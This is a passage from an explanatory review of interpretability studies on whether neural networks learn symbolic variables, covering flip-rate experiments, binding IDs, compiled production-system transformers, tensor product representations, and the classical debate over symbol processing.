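Li and Webb conclude that symbolic computation depends mainly on data diversity, not architecture. Their results show that attention isn't necessary, but their broader conclusion is less secure because they tested the modified transformers only with 10,000 tokens, where the standard transformer already scored 100 percent. Differences between designs would be easier to see at an intermediate level of diversity. Design also had a large effect in their comparison of network sizes, where changing only the size raised the flip rate at convergence from 0 to 96 percent.

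Other evidence suggests that architecture affects how much data a network needs. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added one trainable number to each attention head to make it easier to compare tokens, which cut the data required by about a factor of ten. Tong and Pehlevan found that perceptrons needed less computation than transformers and generalised better on several relational puzzles from psychology. On a regression task, though, the plain perceptron quickly got worse as the number of examples in the prompt increased.

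### What a flip shows in a network without heads

The intervention is less specific in a perceptron than in a transformer. In a transformer, the third token comes before the unfinished line, and information flows only forward, so the vector at that position contains no information about the last two tokens. Changing it can alter the answer only by changing what the network takes from the example. A perceptron has no separate vector for the third token, so Li and Webb add the difference between the two averages to its whole hidden state, which mixes information from all five tokens.

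Suppose a perceptron computes one number that is positive if the third token matches the first and negative if it matches the second. Later layers output the fourth token when the number is positive and the fifth when it is negative. Swapping the average states would reverse the sign, so the flip rate would be 100 percent. The signal for the rule doesn't depend on which tokens appear, but as with the patching in Llama, it could mean "copy the fourth token" rather than A.

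The flip rate is still informative. Some networks with excellent accuracy scored near zero, so solving the task doesn't guarantee a high score. The intervention also leaves the experimenter little freedom, since it only subtracts one average and adds another. By contrast, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed arbitrarily complex mappings between a network's internal states and the steps of an algorithm. On a task that requires working out which of two people receives something, their interventions succeeded 100 percent of the time in language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

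The more modest conclusion is that varied data pushes both kinds of network towards a token-independent signal for the rule. Li and Webb leave open how a perceptron implements its symbolic mechanism.

### Rotation in place of lookup

The networks also have to apply the rule to the last two tokens. In Li and Webb's transformers, the vector at the last position comes to hold both A2 and B2 in separate subspaces (sets of directions), and only one subspace feeds the output in the later layers. Depending on the rule, the network rotates the vector so that the correct token ends up in that subspace. Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads in these transformers.

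In a toy version, the vector has two numbers (*a*, *b*), where *a* carries the content of A2 and *b* carries the content of B2, and only the second number reaches the output. Under ABB the network leaves the vector unchanged and outputs *b*. Under ABA it rotates the vector by 90 degrees to (−*b*, *a*) and outputs *a*.

To follow this change through the layers, they trained simple decoders on prompts ending in the same two tokens, x and y, in either order. The answer is x when x comes first under ABA or second under ABB. A decoder trained on one rule to recognise when x is the answer could be detecting either x's role or its status as the answer, and testing it on the other rule shows which. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that fit each interpretation, with layers numbered from zero.

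| Layers | Decoder reads the role | Decoder reads the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 71 | 29 |
| 6 | 27 | 73 |
| 7 to 11 | 0 | 100 |

Early layers represent which token is A and which is B, regardless of the rule, and later layers represent which token is the answer. When plotted, the vectors move along an arc between these two arrangements. This is consistent with a rotation but doesn't establish that the network performs one. The decoders would give the same results if one component wrote the answer into the stream and another erased the roles, so intervening on the rotation itself would be a better test.

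Llama's final position holds a variable, which retrieval heads use to find a token stored elsewhere. The small transformers instead have both candidate tokens at the last position when they apply the rule, so they don't need to retrieve one. The study therefore shows what encourages the first of the three stages, but provides little evidence about the other two.

Li and Webb suspect that the missing symbolic induction heads require a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. Their prompts also contained only one example, so the model had no labels from several lines to combine. The single example can't be the whole reason, because Wessel found symbolic induction heads active in much larger pretrained models even with one example. Those models had learned from text in which the number and layout of examples varied widely.

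### Linking entities to attributes

To check whether the effect of diversity extends to another problem, Li and Webb trained networks on prompts of the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", but with arbitrary tokens instead of these words. They based the task on Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs, which mark a name and its attribute as belonging to the same pair.

The flip test here swaps the average vector for "first pair" with the one for "second pair" at the last token, and measures how often the network then gives the other entity's attribute. The vectors were estimated from half of the entities and tested on the rest. The flip rate was 100 percent when any token could be an entity or an attribute, and fell to 44 percent when each token had a fixed role. The rate was 23 percent with a vocabulary of five tokens and near 100 percent with larger ones. Five tokens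 allow only a few hundred different prompts, which a network can memorise. A perceptron without attention also reached 100 percent.

Fixed roles were less harmful here than in the ABA task. Ordinary language is closer to the fixed-role condition, since names rarely serve as adjectives, but Feng and Steinhardt still found binding IDs in large pretrained models. The large vocabulary of real language may compensate for fixed roles, as vocabulary size did in the reversed-role test.

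The task is a weaker test of abstraction than the ABA puzzle because a standard induction head can solve it by finding the earlier "Bob" and copying what followed. Patching suggests that the transformer used a slightly different method. Two heads in its first layer carried the position of the matching pair, and heads in later layers used this position to fetch the attribute. This resembles the other way of building an induction head, in which a "duplicate token" head finds an earlier copy of the token and passes on its position. Li and Webb's "binding ID" could therefore be the position of a match.

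### Longer patterns in very small transformers

Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, had trained even smaller transformers on a wider variety of rules. Their patterns are eight items long and use the variables A, B and C. Each prompt contains four strings of digits that follow the same pattern, as in this example for AABBCCAC:

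```
33117737 | 66227767 | 99558898 | 99335595
```

The network predicts each digit from the ones before it. When a variable first appears in a string, the network has to guess its digit, but it should get the last digit right if it has worked out the pattern. The researchers made 1,806 patterns and kept a fifth of them out of training to test the network on unfamiliar rules. In Li and Webb's experiments, by contrast, the networks had been trained on all the possible rules.

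All five three-layer networks got the last digit of the fourth string right at least 98 percent of the time. Four of the five two-layer networks scored between 96 and 100 percent, and the fifth reached only 60 percent. One-layer networks failed, as would be expected if the solution requires a head that uses the output of an earlier layer.

The vocabulary contained only nine digits, but there were more than 1,400 training patterns. The networks' ability to generalise at all fits the finding that a variety of rules can make up for a small vocabulary, although Al-Saeedi and Härmä didn't measure whether the networks represented variables.

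They identified a head they call an "abstraction head". While the network reads the second string, this head attends to the item in the first string that corresponds to the next item in the second. At the first 6 of "66227767", for example, it attends to the second 3 of "33117737". Despite its name, it is closer to a symbolic induction head than to a symbol abstraction head, because it attends across examples to find what comes next. The abstraction head never appeared in the first layer.

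The evidence for abstraction is thin because it consists of attention patterns. Every string has eight digits and a separator, so the corresponding next item in the previous string is always eight places back. A head could find that item by position alone, and the digit it finds is usually the wrong answer for the new string. Something must translate "3 in the first string" into "6 in the second", and Al-Saeedi and Härmä didn't identify what does this. When they moved the list of variables to the start of the prompt, some networks solved the task without developing an abstraction head.

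### Tokens whose meaning changes with the prompt

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) made the tokens themselves behave like variables, whereas tokens in the ABA puzzle only fill the roles of variables. Each prompt is a list of up to 200 equations such as "qp = q", in which the letters stand for the elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, like hours on a clock under addition. The letters change meaning with every prompt, so a network can't learn that q always means "one o'clock" and has to work out the answer from the equations in the prompt.

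A four-layer transformer learned this task almost perfectly and could also handle groups that were absent from its training. To see how, the researchers wrote five simple procedures and counted how many prompts each could solve. Copying an identical equation from earlier in the prompt solved most ordinary prompts. When they removed these equations and their mirror images, such as "pq" for "qp", two procedures became more important.

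The first procedure relies on the identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, as adding zero does. One head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the letter that earlier equations show to be the identity, so the network answers with the other letter. In the second procedure, the network eliminates impossible answers. For example, if p, q and r name the hours on a three-hour clock, the prompt might contain "qq = r" and "qp = q" and then ask "qr = ?". Combining q with different letters must give different results, so r and q are ruled out and the answer is p.

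Neither procedure depends on which letters appear, so both are abstract in the sense of the ABA test. But the network doesn't seem to follow the three stages. None of the mechanisms that Todd and colleagues isolated gives a letter a token-independent label, such as "one o'clock", and then looks up which letter has that label. The identity procedure does something similar for a single role, and elimination compares sets of letters. Head 6 of the last layer also does more than one job, copying answers in some prompts and suppressing the identity letter in others.

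The causal evidence for elimination has a weakness that the flip rate doesn't share. Todd and colleagues trained a search procedure to find a 16-dimensional subspace that, when replaced, would produce the answer they predicted, and the replacement worked 99.8 percent of the time. Such a replacement may activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as Grant and colleagues warned of other interventions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can happen when the replaced direction combines one that later layers ignore with a normally inactive one that affects the answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which changing one such direction reduced the relevant logit difference by 46.7 percent, while replacing the whole component that contained it barely reduced the difference. To support their interpretation, Todd and colleagues also trained decoders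 that could identify from the subspace which letters belong to the same group.

### Following variables through a program

The retrieval stage has a closer counterpart in a study by Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* Their prompts are 17-line programs that assign numbers or other variables to letters, then ask for the value of one letter. A shortened example is:

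```
k = 2
c = 7
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

The answer is 2, found in three steps: from w to j, from j to k, and from k to 2. The full programs need up to four steps and contain other chains as distractors. A 12-layer transformer trained on 450,000 such programs got more than 99.9 percent of new programs right.

The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only to answer with a number and scored about 12 percent. It then jumped to 56 percent by favouring numbers on the first two lines, which works fairly often because long chains tend to start early in the program. Much later, it learned to follow the chains.

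To find out how, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and patched the resulting activations into a run on the original program. The number moved along the chain through successive layers. In the example, the "k" on the third line receives the 2 from the first line, the "j" on the fourth line receives it from the third, and the question about w receives it from the fourth. A few heads in layers 6 to 9 do most of this copying, and one of them handles two different steps. Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory, in which heads use a variable's name to find its value.

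They also found separate subspaces for numbers and variable names. Swapping only the number subspace changed the answer as predicted 92 percent of the time, and swapping only the name subspace did so 87 percent of the time. These subspaces came from decoders trained to recognise numbers and names, whereas the algebra study searched for directions that would change the answer.

This is good evidence that transformers can learn to bind a name to a value and look it up. But the variables here are visible letters that have already occurred in the program, so the network can find them by matching tokens. *Assign and Add* (2026), which analyses a two-layer transformer that adds numbers assigned to variables, notes that variable binding often relies on an induction-head circuit. A variable in the ABA puzzle has no name in the prompt, so a network has to construct it by comparing tokens. The programs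 therefore don't provide evidence about symbol abstraction or about inferring a rule from examples.

The two models also retrieve values at different stages. Retrieval heads in Llama follow a pointer only at the end, after the model has predicted a variable. The transformer trained on programs retrieves values along the way, so the number has usually reached the last link of the chain before the network answers.

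The network kept the shortcut from the second phase after it learned to follow chains. In programs whose answer was on the first line, patching still showed the number moving to the final position in an early layer without passing through the chain. The network used the general mechanism only where the shortcut would fail. Li and Webb showed that a variable can appear long after a network has found a statistical solution, but a rising flip rate isn't enough to tell whether the older solution is still active on the prompts where it works.

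## Symbolic models written into networks or fitted to them

Two projects involving the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky started from an explicit symbolic model, whereas the experiments described so far started from a network and searched it for symbolic parts. In one project, he and his colleagues wrote a symbolic program and converted it into the weights of a transformer. In the other, he and another group fitted a symbolic formula to the internal vectors of networks trained in the usual way.

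### A program for filling in templates

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, asked how a transformer could follow an abstract template after one example. Their main case, called Swap, looks like this:

```
example        Q R S V T U     A T U V R S
new question   Q F G V J K L   A
answer         J K L V F G
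```

Q marks the start of a question and A the start of an answer, so this A is unrelated to the variable A. The symbol V separates two slots, x and y, and the answer swaps their contents. A slot can hold several symbols, and the number can differ between the example and the new question.

The ABA puzzle with one example is a simpler case of the same task. Its template is "Q x ^ y A x", and the ABB template is "Q x ^ y A y".

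They wrote the solution in a language they designed, PSL (Production System Language). A production is a rule with a condition and an action. Sets of such rules were a standard design in early symbolic AI, and several theories of human thinking still use them. In PSL, every position in the text has a few named variables, such as its symbol, its region (for instance, "new question") and its field, meaning the slot or separator it belongs to. A production lets one position, *N*, take a value from another position, *n*, when their variables meet the condition. One example is:

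if symbol[*n*] = symbol[*N*], set field[*N*] to field[*n*]

If several positions meet the condition, the production normally uses the leftmost one.

The program first parses the prompt. Every position starts with its own position number as its field, and the markers Q and A determine the regions. V occurs in both questions, so it must be a separator, because the contents of slots have to change. The production above then gives the T in the example answer the same field as the T in the example question. Finally, the new question takes over the fields of the example question, with the separators showing where each slot begins. The result is:

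```
region   example question   example answer   new question     new answer
symbol   Q R S V T U        A T U V R S      Q F G V J K L    A
field    Q x x V y y        A y y V x x      Q x x V y y y    A
```

In the program, x and y are the numbers 2 and 5, the positions where the two slots begin in the example.

The program writes the answer using two operations. ContField continues a slot by finding the last symbol written in the new question and copying the symbol after it, if both are in the same slot. Smolensky and colleagues point out that a standard induction head does the same. NextField moves on to another slot and needs two productions. The first finds where the current field ends in the example answer and reads the field that follows. The second finds where that field begins in the new question and copies its first symbol.

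| Latest symbol | Operation | What it finds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (marker) | NextField | y follows the marker in the example answer, and y begins with J in the new question | J |
| J | ContField | K follows J in the same slot | K |
| K | ContField | L follows K in the same slot | L |
| L | NextField | V follows y in the example answer | V |
| V | NextField | x follows V in the example answer, and x begins with F in the new question | F |
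| F | ContField | G follows F in the same slot | G |

On the ABA puzzle, this program follows the three stages that Yang and colleagues proposed. The matching production acts as a symbol abstraction head, since it compares symbols and passes on a field. The first half of NextField predicts which field comes next, like a symbolic induction head, and the second half fetches that field's content, like a retrieval head.

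The program also specifies where the symbol must be, which the three-stage account leaves open. The second half of NextField requires it to be in the new question, so the program can't fetch the content of x from the example by mistake. Smolensky and colleagues suggest that their region labels correspond to the binding IDs found by Feng and Steinhardt.

The program also differs from what Yang and colleagues measured. NextField finds its place in the example by the field that came before, whereas the symbolic induction heads in Llama matched mainly on position.

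### From rules to weights

A compiler, a program that translates one language into another, turns each production into one layer with a single attention head. The template-filling network has 29 such layers. Each variable has its own block of entries in the vector, one for each possible value. The entry for the current value is 1 and the others are 0.

When the next field is y, the second half of NextField needs a symbol that, apart from some bookkeeping, belongs to y, is in the new question, and comes first in its slot. The query has a 1 for each requirement and the key has a 1 for each of a position's actual values, so their dot product counts how many requirements the position meets. J scores 3. K scores 2 because it isn't first in its slot, and the T in the example answer scores 2 because it isn't in the new question.

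With these scores, an ordinary softmax would give J only about 2.7 times as much weight as K. The compiled network instead attends only to a position that meets every requirement. If no position does, the layer changes nothing.

The layer must then overwrite an old value, but it can only add to the residual stream. Suppose a block holds (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 1). The layer adds twice the new value, which gives (1, 2), and a clean-up step replaces the largest entry with 1 and the rest with 0, leaving (0, 1).

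Smolensky and colleagues ran the compiled network on 1,000 prompts from each of four test sets, and it answered all of them correctly. They also trained ordinary networks from scratch on about 280,000 prompts. The table compares the compiled network with a trained transformer that has attention heads but no MLPs.

| Test prompts | Compiled network (% correct) | Trained transformer (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
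| Same kind as in training | 100 | 99.9 |
| Slots filled with new symbols | 100 | 0.7 |
| Seven symbols in every slot | 100 | 71.2 |
| Seven slots | 100 | 33.5 |

The transformer was trained on templates with one, two or four slots, and with slots of one, two or four symbols. The "new" symbols had appeared during training only in prompts that repeat a single symbol. The trained transformer's failure on these symbols resembles what Li and Webb saw in networks whose training tied each token to one role.

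Large language models also made many errors on the task. In September 2024, GPT-4 solved 75 of 100 one-example prompts and Llama-3.1 70B solved 12. The same Llama model has the three kinds of head and solves nearly all ABA and ABB puzzles. Those puzzles had two examples and one-token answers, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the heads were clearly not enough to solve templates in general.

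### What the compiled network leaves open

The compiled network shows that a transformer-like network can carry out a symbolic program exactly. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their work concerns "computability, and not learnability", so it is not evidence that training would produce this program.

Besides its all-or-nothing attention, their network differs from ordinary transformers in that it has no MLPs and can repeat a block of layers until nothing changes. When it moves on to the next output, it passes along the whole final vector, whereas a language model passes along only the chosen token. The V in the example question can't count as a separator until the new question repeats it, so one parsing production has to attend to later positions, which Llama's heads can't do.

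The task doesn't allow a symbol to occur twice within a question or an answer, so a formula with two pairs of brackets needs different symbols for each pair. The program also can't handle a template inside another template, though Smolensky and colleagues report promising early work on nested functions.

PSL can express every computable function, not just this task. They prove this by showing how to translate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, into PSL. Each instruction of the machine becomes five layers, and the network repeats the whole stack until the computation ends.

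This generality makes PSL less useful as a hypothesis about trained networks. PSL can express "copy the token four places back" as easily as the three-stage procedure, so finding that a network follows some PSL program wouldn't show which of the two it uses. The template-filling program makes more specific predictions. For each production, some head in a trained network should have a matching attention pattern, and all the symbols in a slot should share a component of their vectors. Smolensky and colleagues don't expect a separate layer for every production, since the transformers they trained had far fewer than 29 layers.

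### Tensor product representations

In the compiled network, each position has its own vector, which holds one symbol and its labels. Adding labels to tokens no longer works when a network has to store several bindings in one vector. If A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), "ks" is (2, 1) and "ixe" is (0, 3), adding all four vectors gives (3, 5) whether A is the label for "ks" or for "ixe".

Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. Here the tokens are the fillers and the variables are the roles. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use this version:

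vector = *W*(sum over *i* of *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ is the vector for a filler and *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, a table that contains every entry of the filler multiplied by every entry of the role. With A bound to "ks" and B to "ixe", the tables are:

```
ks as A       ixe as B      sum
2  0          0  0          2  0
1  0     +    0  3     =    1  3
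```

Multiplying the sum by A = (1, 0) gives the token that A stands for. The top row gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 and the bottom row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), which is "ks". Multiplying by B gives (0, 3), which is "ixe". Swapping the two tokens would change the sum to [[0, 2], [3, 1]], so the sum records which token is bound to which variable.

This operation, called unbinding, takes a variable and returns its token, as the retrieval stage requires. It is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, although the multiplier differs from the role vector itself when the role vectors aren't at right angles.

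The matrix *W* and the vector *b* convert the table into a list of the length the network uses. They can also stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the list can have the table's structure even if no single entry corresponds to a variable or a token.

### Fitting the formula to a network

McCoy and colleagues test for this structure with a method called DISCOVER, which an earlier paper, *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), introduced for recurrent networks. The researcher first chooses a role scheme, a rule that gives every item in the input a role. Training then finds the filler vectors, role vectors, *W* and *b* that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, the researcher replaces the network's vectors with the formula's and measures how often the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

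They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. These were multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks, ordinary transformers, and transformers that had to encode the whole list in one vector. The best role scheme labeled each letter with its position counted from both ends of the list. With the formula's vectors substituted in, average accuracy was at least 97.3 percent for every combination of network and task, and above 99 percent for all but one.

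A flexible formula could fit almost anything, so it matters that some versions of this one failed. When every letter had the same role, the substitution failed on tasks that depend on order, as it should. The same scheme worked much better for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. A scheme based on each letter's neighbours did worse than one based on position, even though it had 729 roles and the positional scheme had only 21.

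McCoy and colleagues next studied seven language models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b. They examined the vector for the full stop after a list or sentence, which could be expected to encode the preceding text. Because the models don't normally reconstruct a sentence from this vector, the researchers trained separate decoders to do so. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula with the roles subject, verb and object worked perfectly in every model.

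For more complicated sentences, the decoders did better with the formula's vectors than with the model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, they reconstructed 96 percent of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71 percent from the model's. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the structure in a noisy form and that the formula removes the noise. These results show what a decoder can extract, but they don't establish that the language model itself uses the structure.

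### Replacing an entire prompt's vectors

To test that, they replaced GPT-OSS's vectors with ones computed from the formula while the model worked on six kinds of problem: arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. They did this in all 25 layers, for every token after the fixed part of the prompt. The best scheme assumed that each token's vector stores that token and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks.

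This is a demanding test, but the researchers did much of the work by writing the procedure that assigns the roles. In arithmetic, a number's role records its place, whether it is negative and which operators have come before it. The good fit shows that the model's vectors contain enough of this structure to produce the answer, but not how the model worked out the structure. The test also counts only correct answers, so it doesn't check whether the altered model makes the same mistakes as the original. That matters most for syllogisms, where GPT-OSS itself scored only 76 percent.

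### Targeted edits

The formula is a sum, so an experimenter can change one binding and leave the rest alone:

new vector = old vector − *W*(old filler ⊗ role) + *W*(new filler ⊗ role)

Suppose "yi", with the vector (1, 1), replaces "ixe" as B in the toy table. Subtracting the table for "ixe" and adding the one for "yi" changes [[2, 0], [1, 3]] to [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. Unbinding B now returns (1, 1), while unbinding A still returns "ks". This kind of edit comes from an earlier study, *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019).

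Such edits worked almost perfectly in the small networks. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on 100 cases each. The table gives some examples.

| Edit in GPT-OSS | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a sum, such as 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8 |
| Change which function a program calls | 95 |
| Change which variable a program passes to the function | 96 |
| Move an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject | 98.0 |
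| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2 |
| Average over all 31 types | 90.3 |

The first edit should change the answer from −14 to −34. After the adjective edit, the model should treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

These edits use vectors computed from a formula and kept at their natural size, so they avoid the doubts raised by Wessel's multiplying a function vector by 25. To replace a filler, the researchers usually needed to edit only the vector at that token. To move an item to a new role, they had to edit the later tokens too, so GPT-OSS seems to spread information about structure over much of the prompt.

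Word order could explain some of the success, since subjects often come early in a sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore compared edits that matched a sentence's grammar with edits that matched only its word order. In the passive sentences, the edits that matched the grammar succeeded at least 94 percent of the time. Most of the edits that matched only word order failed, but one type still worked 53 percent of the time in sentences with a relative clause, so word order probably contributes in some cases.

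### New pairs of fillers and roles

A network could pass all these tests without combining fillers and roles systematically. It might store "C in third place" as a single unit, with no connection to C in fourth place or D in third. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of the data used to fit the formula, then tested the formula on inputs that contained them. The networks had seen these pairs during training, so this tests how they represent them.

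Suppose the formula has never encountered K first, C third or D fourth, and the list is K M C D Q W. If the network stored pairs as separate units, the formula could place M, Q and W but would have to guess how the other three letters fill the three remaining places. There are six arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. With *n* new pairs, the baseline is

chance of the right arrangement = 1 / *n*!

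where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This gives 50 percent for two pairs, 17 percent for three and 4 percent for four.

The formula did far better than the baseline in nearly every case, including all seven language models. The exceptions were the ordinary transformers trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This is good evidence that networks often build a representation of a pair from separate representations of the filler and the role. A variable needs this property to work with any token.

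### What the fit says about the three stages

If a network solving the ABA puzzle forms representations like these, "ks" would be a filler, A would be its role, and retrieval would be a form of unbinding. But McCoy and colleagues didn't test this puzzle, and their method describes a network's vectors without showing which heads produced them. A transformer doesn't normally compute tensor products, so some other operation must create the filler-role structure.

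GPT-2 XL's full-stop vectors fit the formula perfectly on simple sentences, yet Yang and colleagues found no significant symbol abstraction heads in the GPT-2 model of that size. A network can therefore have role-filler structure without the first stage of the proposed mechanism, at least for roles such as subject and object, which it could learn from ordinary text. In the ABA puzzle, by contrast, it has to infer the roles from the examples in the prompt.

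A good fit also doesn't show that the network multiplies fillers by roles. The formula covers a large family of binding methods, including, for a single pair, the additive binding IDs found by Feng and Steinhardt. If every filler and role vector has an extra entry fixed at 1, the tensor product contains a copy of each vector, and *W* can add the copies. The formula could therefore fit a model that labels "ks" by adding a vector for A. Addition fails to bind fillers to roles only when one vector holds several pairs, as in the full-stop experiments.

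The method could help determine whether the label means A or "first item on the line", which the ABA experiments leave open. For the rule AABA, one role scheme could give the first, second and fourth items the same role, and another could give each of the four positions its own role. The positional scheme might fit well even if the model used variables, because it contains more information than the variable scheme. A good fit with only the two roles A and B would be more informative, especially if it extended to tokens that did not appear in those roles when the formula was fitted.

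## What would count as genuine symbol processing

Whether a language model uses symbols depends partly on what a symbol is, and people in this dispute have defined the word differently. In *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of the paperback edition of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) says it isn't useful to ask whether multilayer perceptrons use symbols, because the answer is "simply a matter of definitions". The useful questions are what representations a system has and what it does with them.

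The literature offers five requirements for genuine symbol processing. Yang and colleagues treat invariance and indirection as its defining features, and they assume binding. The fourth requirement, free recombination, comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn. The fifth is that the symbols play a causal role, since a pattern that a decoder can read but the model never uses wouldn't explain the model's behavior.

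| Requirement | What it demands | Studies that bear on it | Result for the ABA puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | A has the same representation whatever token fills it | similarity measurements, decoders tested on new tokens | largely met in one prompt layout, despite some leftover token identity |
| Indirection | the variable refers to content stored elsewhere | patching, transplants between prompts with no shared tokens | met, but the pointer may be to a position |
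| Binding | the model tracks which token fills A at the moment | swaps of binding IDs in other tasks | assumed, not tested directly |
| Free recombination | any filler can go with any role | random tokens in the puzzle, edits to vectors in other tasks | met for tokens, hardly tested for larger structures |
| Causal role | changing the variable changes the answer to match | patching, ablation, transplants | met for a signal that carries the rule |

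The ABA puzzle is a weak test of recombination because its variables only fill places in a short, flat list, whereas sentences can contain other sentences, as in "He believes that she knows that it's raining". Marcus divides symbol manipulation into separate hypotheses, including that the mind represents abstract relations between variables and that it has recursively structured representations, in which a structure can contain others. The puzzle tests only the hypothesis about variables, so even perfect evidence for the three stages would leave much of the classical account untested.

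### Fodor and Pylyshyn: systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from the fact that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", which they called systematicity. A classical system builds complex expressions from symbols and operates on their structure. If the mind is such a system, systematicity is easy to explain, because the two sentences have the same parts and the same operations apply to both. A network might have both abilities, but different training could have given it only one. So the fact that a mind is a network doesn't explain why its abilities come in such pairs.

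They didn't deny that the brain is a network. They held that a theory of the mind has to describe the operations on states that represent things in the world, whatever those states are made of. They accepted that a classical system could run on a network, but the network would merely implement that system, and the correct psychology would still be classical.

The argument requires the architecture to guarantee symbols, so finding variables and pointers inside Llama isn't enough to confirm it. Li and Webb trained transformers of the same design from scratch, and these learned a token-independent variable from varied data but a statistical shortcut from less varied data. This is evidence that a transformer's architecture doesn't guarantee symbols. If symbols depend on training, a system can be systematic in one area and not in another, and its architecture alone won't explain the difference.

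In an early reply, *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structured representation could not be the main point of disagreement. By that standard, finding structure in a language model doesn't settle the dispute either. It also matters whether the structure plays the role that the classical theory assigns to it.

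### Marcus: rules that cover every case

*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a later chapter of the same book, gives a stricter test than systematicity, using functions that apply to every input and give each input its own output. The simplest is identity, f(*x*) = *x*. A learner that gets identity right for any new input can't be relying on memory, because each new input needs a new output. Looking up entries in a table that pairs 1 with Adam and 2 with Eve doesn't count as following a rule, because the table covers only those entries.

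Marcus accepts that networks can have rules. A network computes identity for every number if one input unit holds the whole value of *x* and connects to one output unit with a weight of 1. Changing the weight or adding a constant gives other straight-line functions, but this network could never learn a phone book, because no formula links the names to the numbers. A network that spreads *x* over several units, such as the digits of a binary number, can compute identity but doesn't have to. It may copy every digit, or it may always write a zero at the end, as Marcus's perceptron did after training on even numbers. Marcus says that when such a network does compute identity, it implements an algebraic rule rather than eliminating the need for one.

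Variables in a trained transformer are therefore compatible with this chapter. Yang and colleagues cite the book for a further claim, that networks need built-in symbol-processing machinery to match human abstraction, and the variables are a problem for that claim. Transformers have no obvious machinery of this kind, and Li and Webb got high flip rates even after removing the features that look most useful for handling symbols.

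A defender of built-in symbols has a better reply, which is that people learn from much less data than language models do. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* estimates that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, compared with trillions for large language models, and notes that models trained on human amounts have much less impressive linguistic abilities. Marcus's infants learned their pattern at seven months, from two minutes of speech. McCoy and colleagues, whose evidence supports learned symbols, concede that reaching human-like cognition from a human amount of data might require a predisposition towards symbols. Llama shows that a learner can do without built-in symbols if it has enough text, but that is more text than a child gets.

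### Yang and colleagues: symbols that networks learn

Yang and colleagues think their results point towards a resolution in which each side of the debate was partly right. They see the heads as evidence against describing language models as "stochastic parrots" that merely reproduce statistical patterns, and against the claim that symbol processing has to be innate. But they also think the results vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they suggest that networks can acquire human-like abilities "only by developing their own form of symbol processing".

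The word "only" makes the claim much stronger, because it means that no model reasons well without symbols. The evidence for this is the survey of 13 models, in which the GPT-2 family did poorly and largely lacked symbol abstraction heads. Li and Webb's networks include apparent counterexamples, since some with a small vocabulary solved new prompts even though swapping their A and B vectors hardly ever changed the answer.

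Someone who accepts "only" could fairly object that those networks lacked the full ability. For example, after training on biased tokens, networks with a small vocabulary failed the reversed-role test. But taken too far, this objection makes the claim true by definition. Suppose abstract reasoning means giving the right answer for every possible token. The right answer depends on the rule, so any network that does this must treat ABA and ABB prompts differently, whatever the tokens. Some function of its internal state therefore separates the two rules. If any such function counts as a symbol, every network that generalises perfectly has symbols, and we can conclude this without looking inside any of them.

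If only the three-stage mechanism counts as genuine symbol processing, the claim is false. Li and Webb's transformers solved the puzzle without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads, and their perceptron solved it without any attention heads.

A more useful claim would be that networks that generalise to unfamiliar tokens represent the rule in one shared form, which their later stages read regardless of the tokens. Experiments can test this. Results so far suggest that this outcome is common but not the only one, and that varied data makes it more likely.

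### McCoy and colleagues: symbols that are approximate

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions on how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists hold that the success of networks lets us drop symbols from theories of the mind, or keep them only as rough descriptions. Implementationalists, among whom they count Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. Limitivists, following Smolensky's 1988 proposal, hold that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice.

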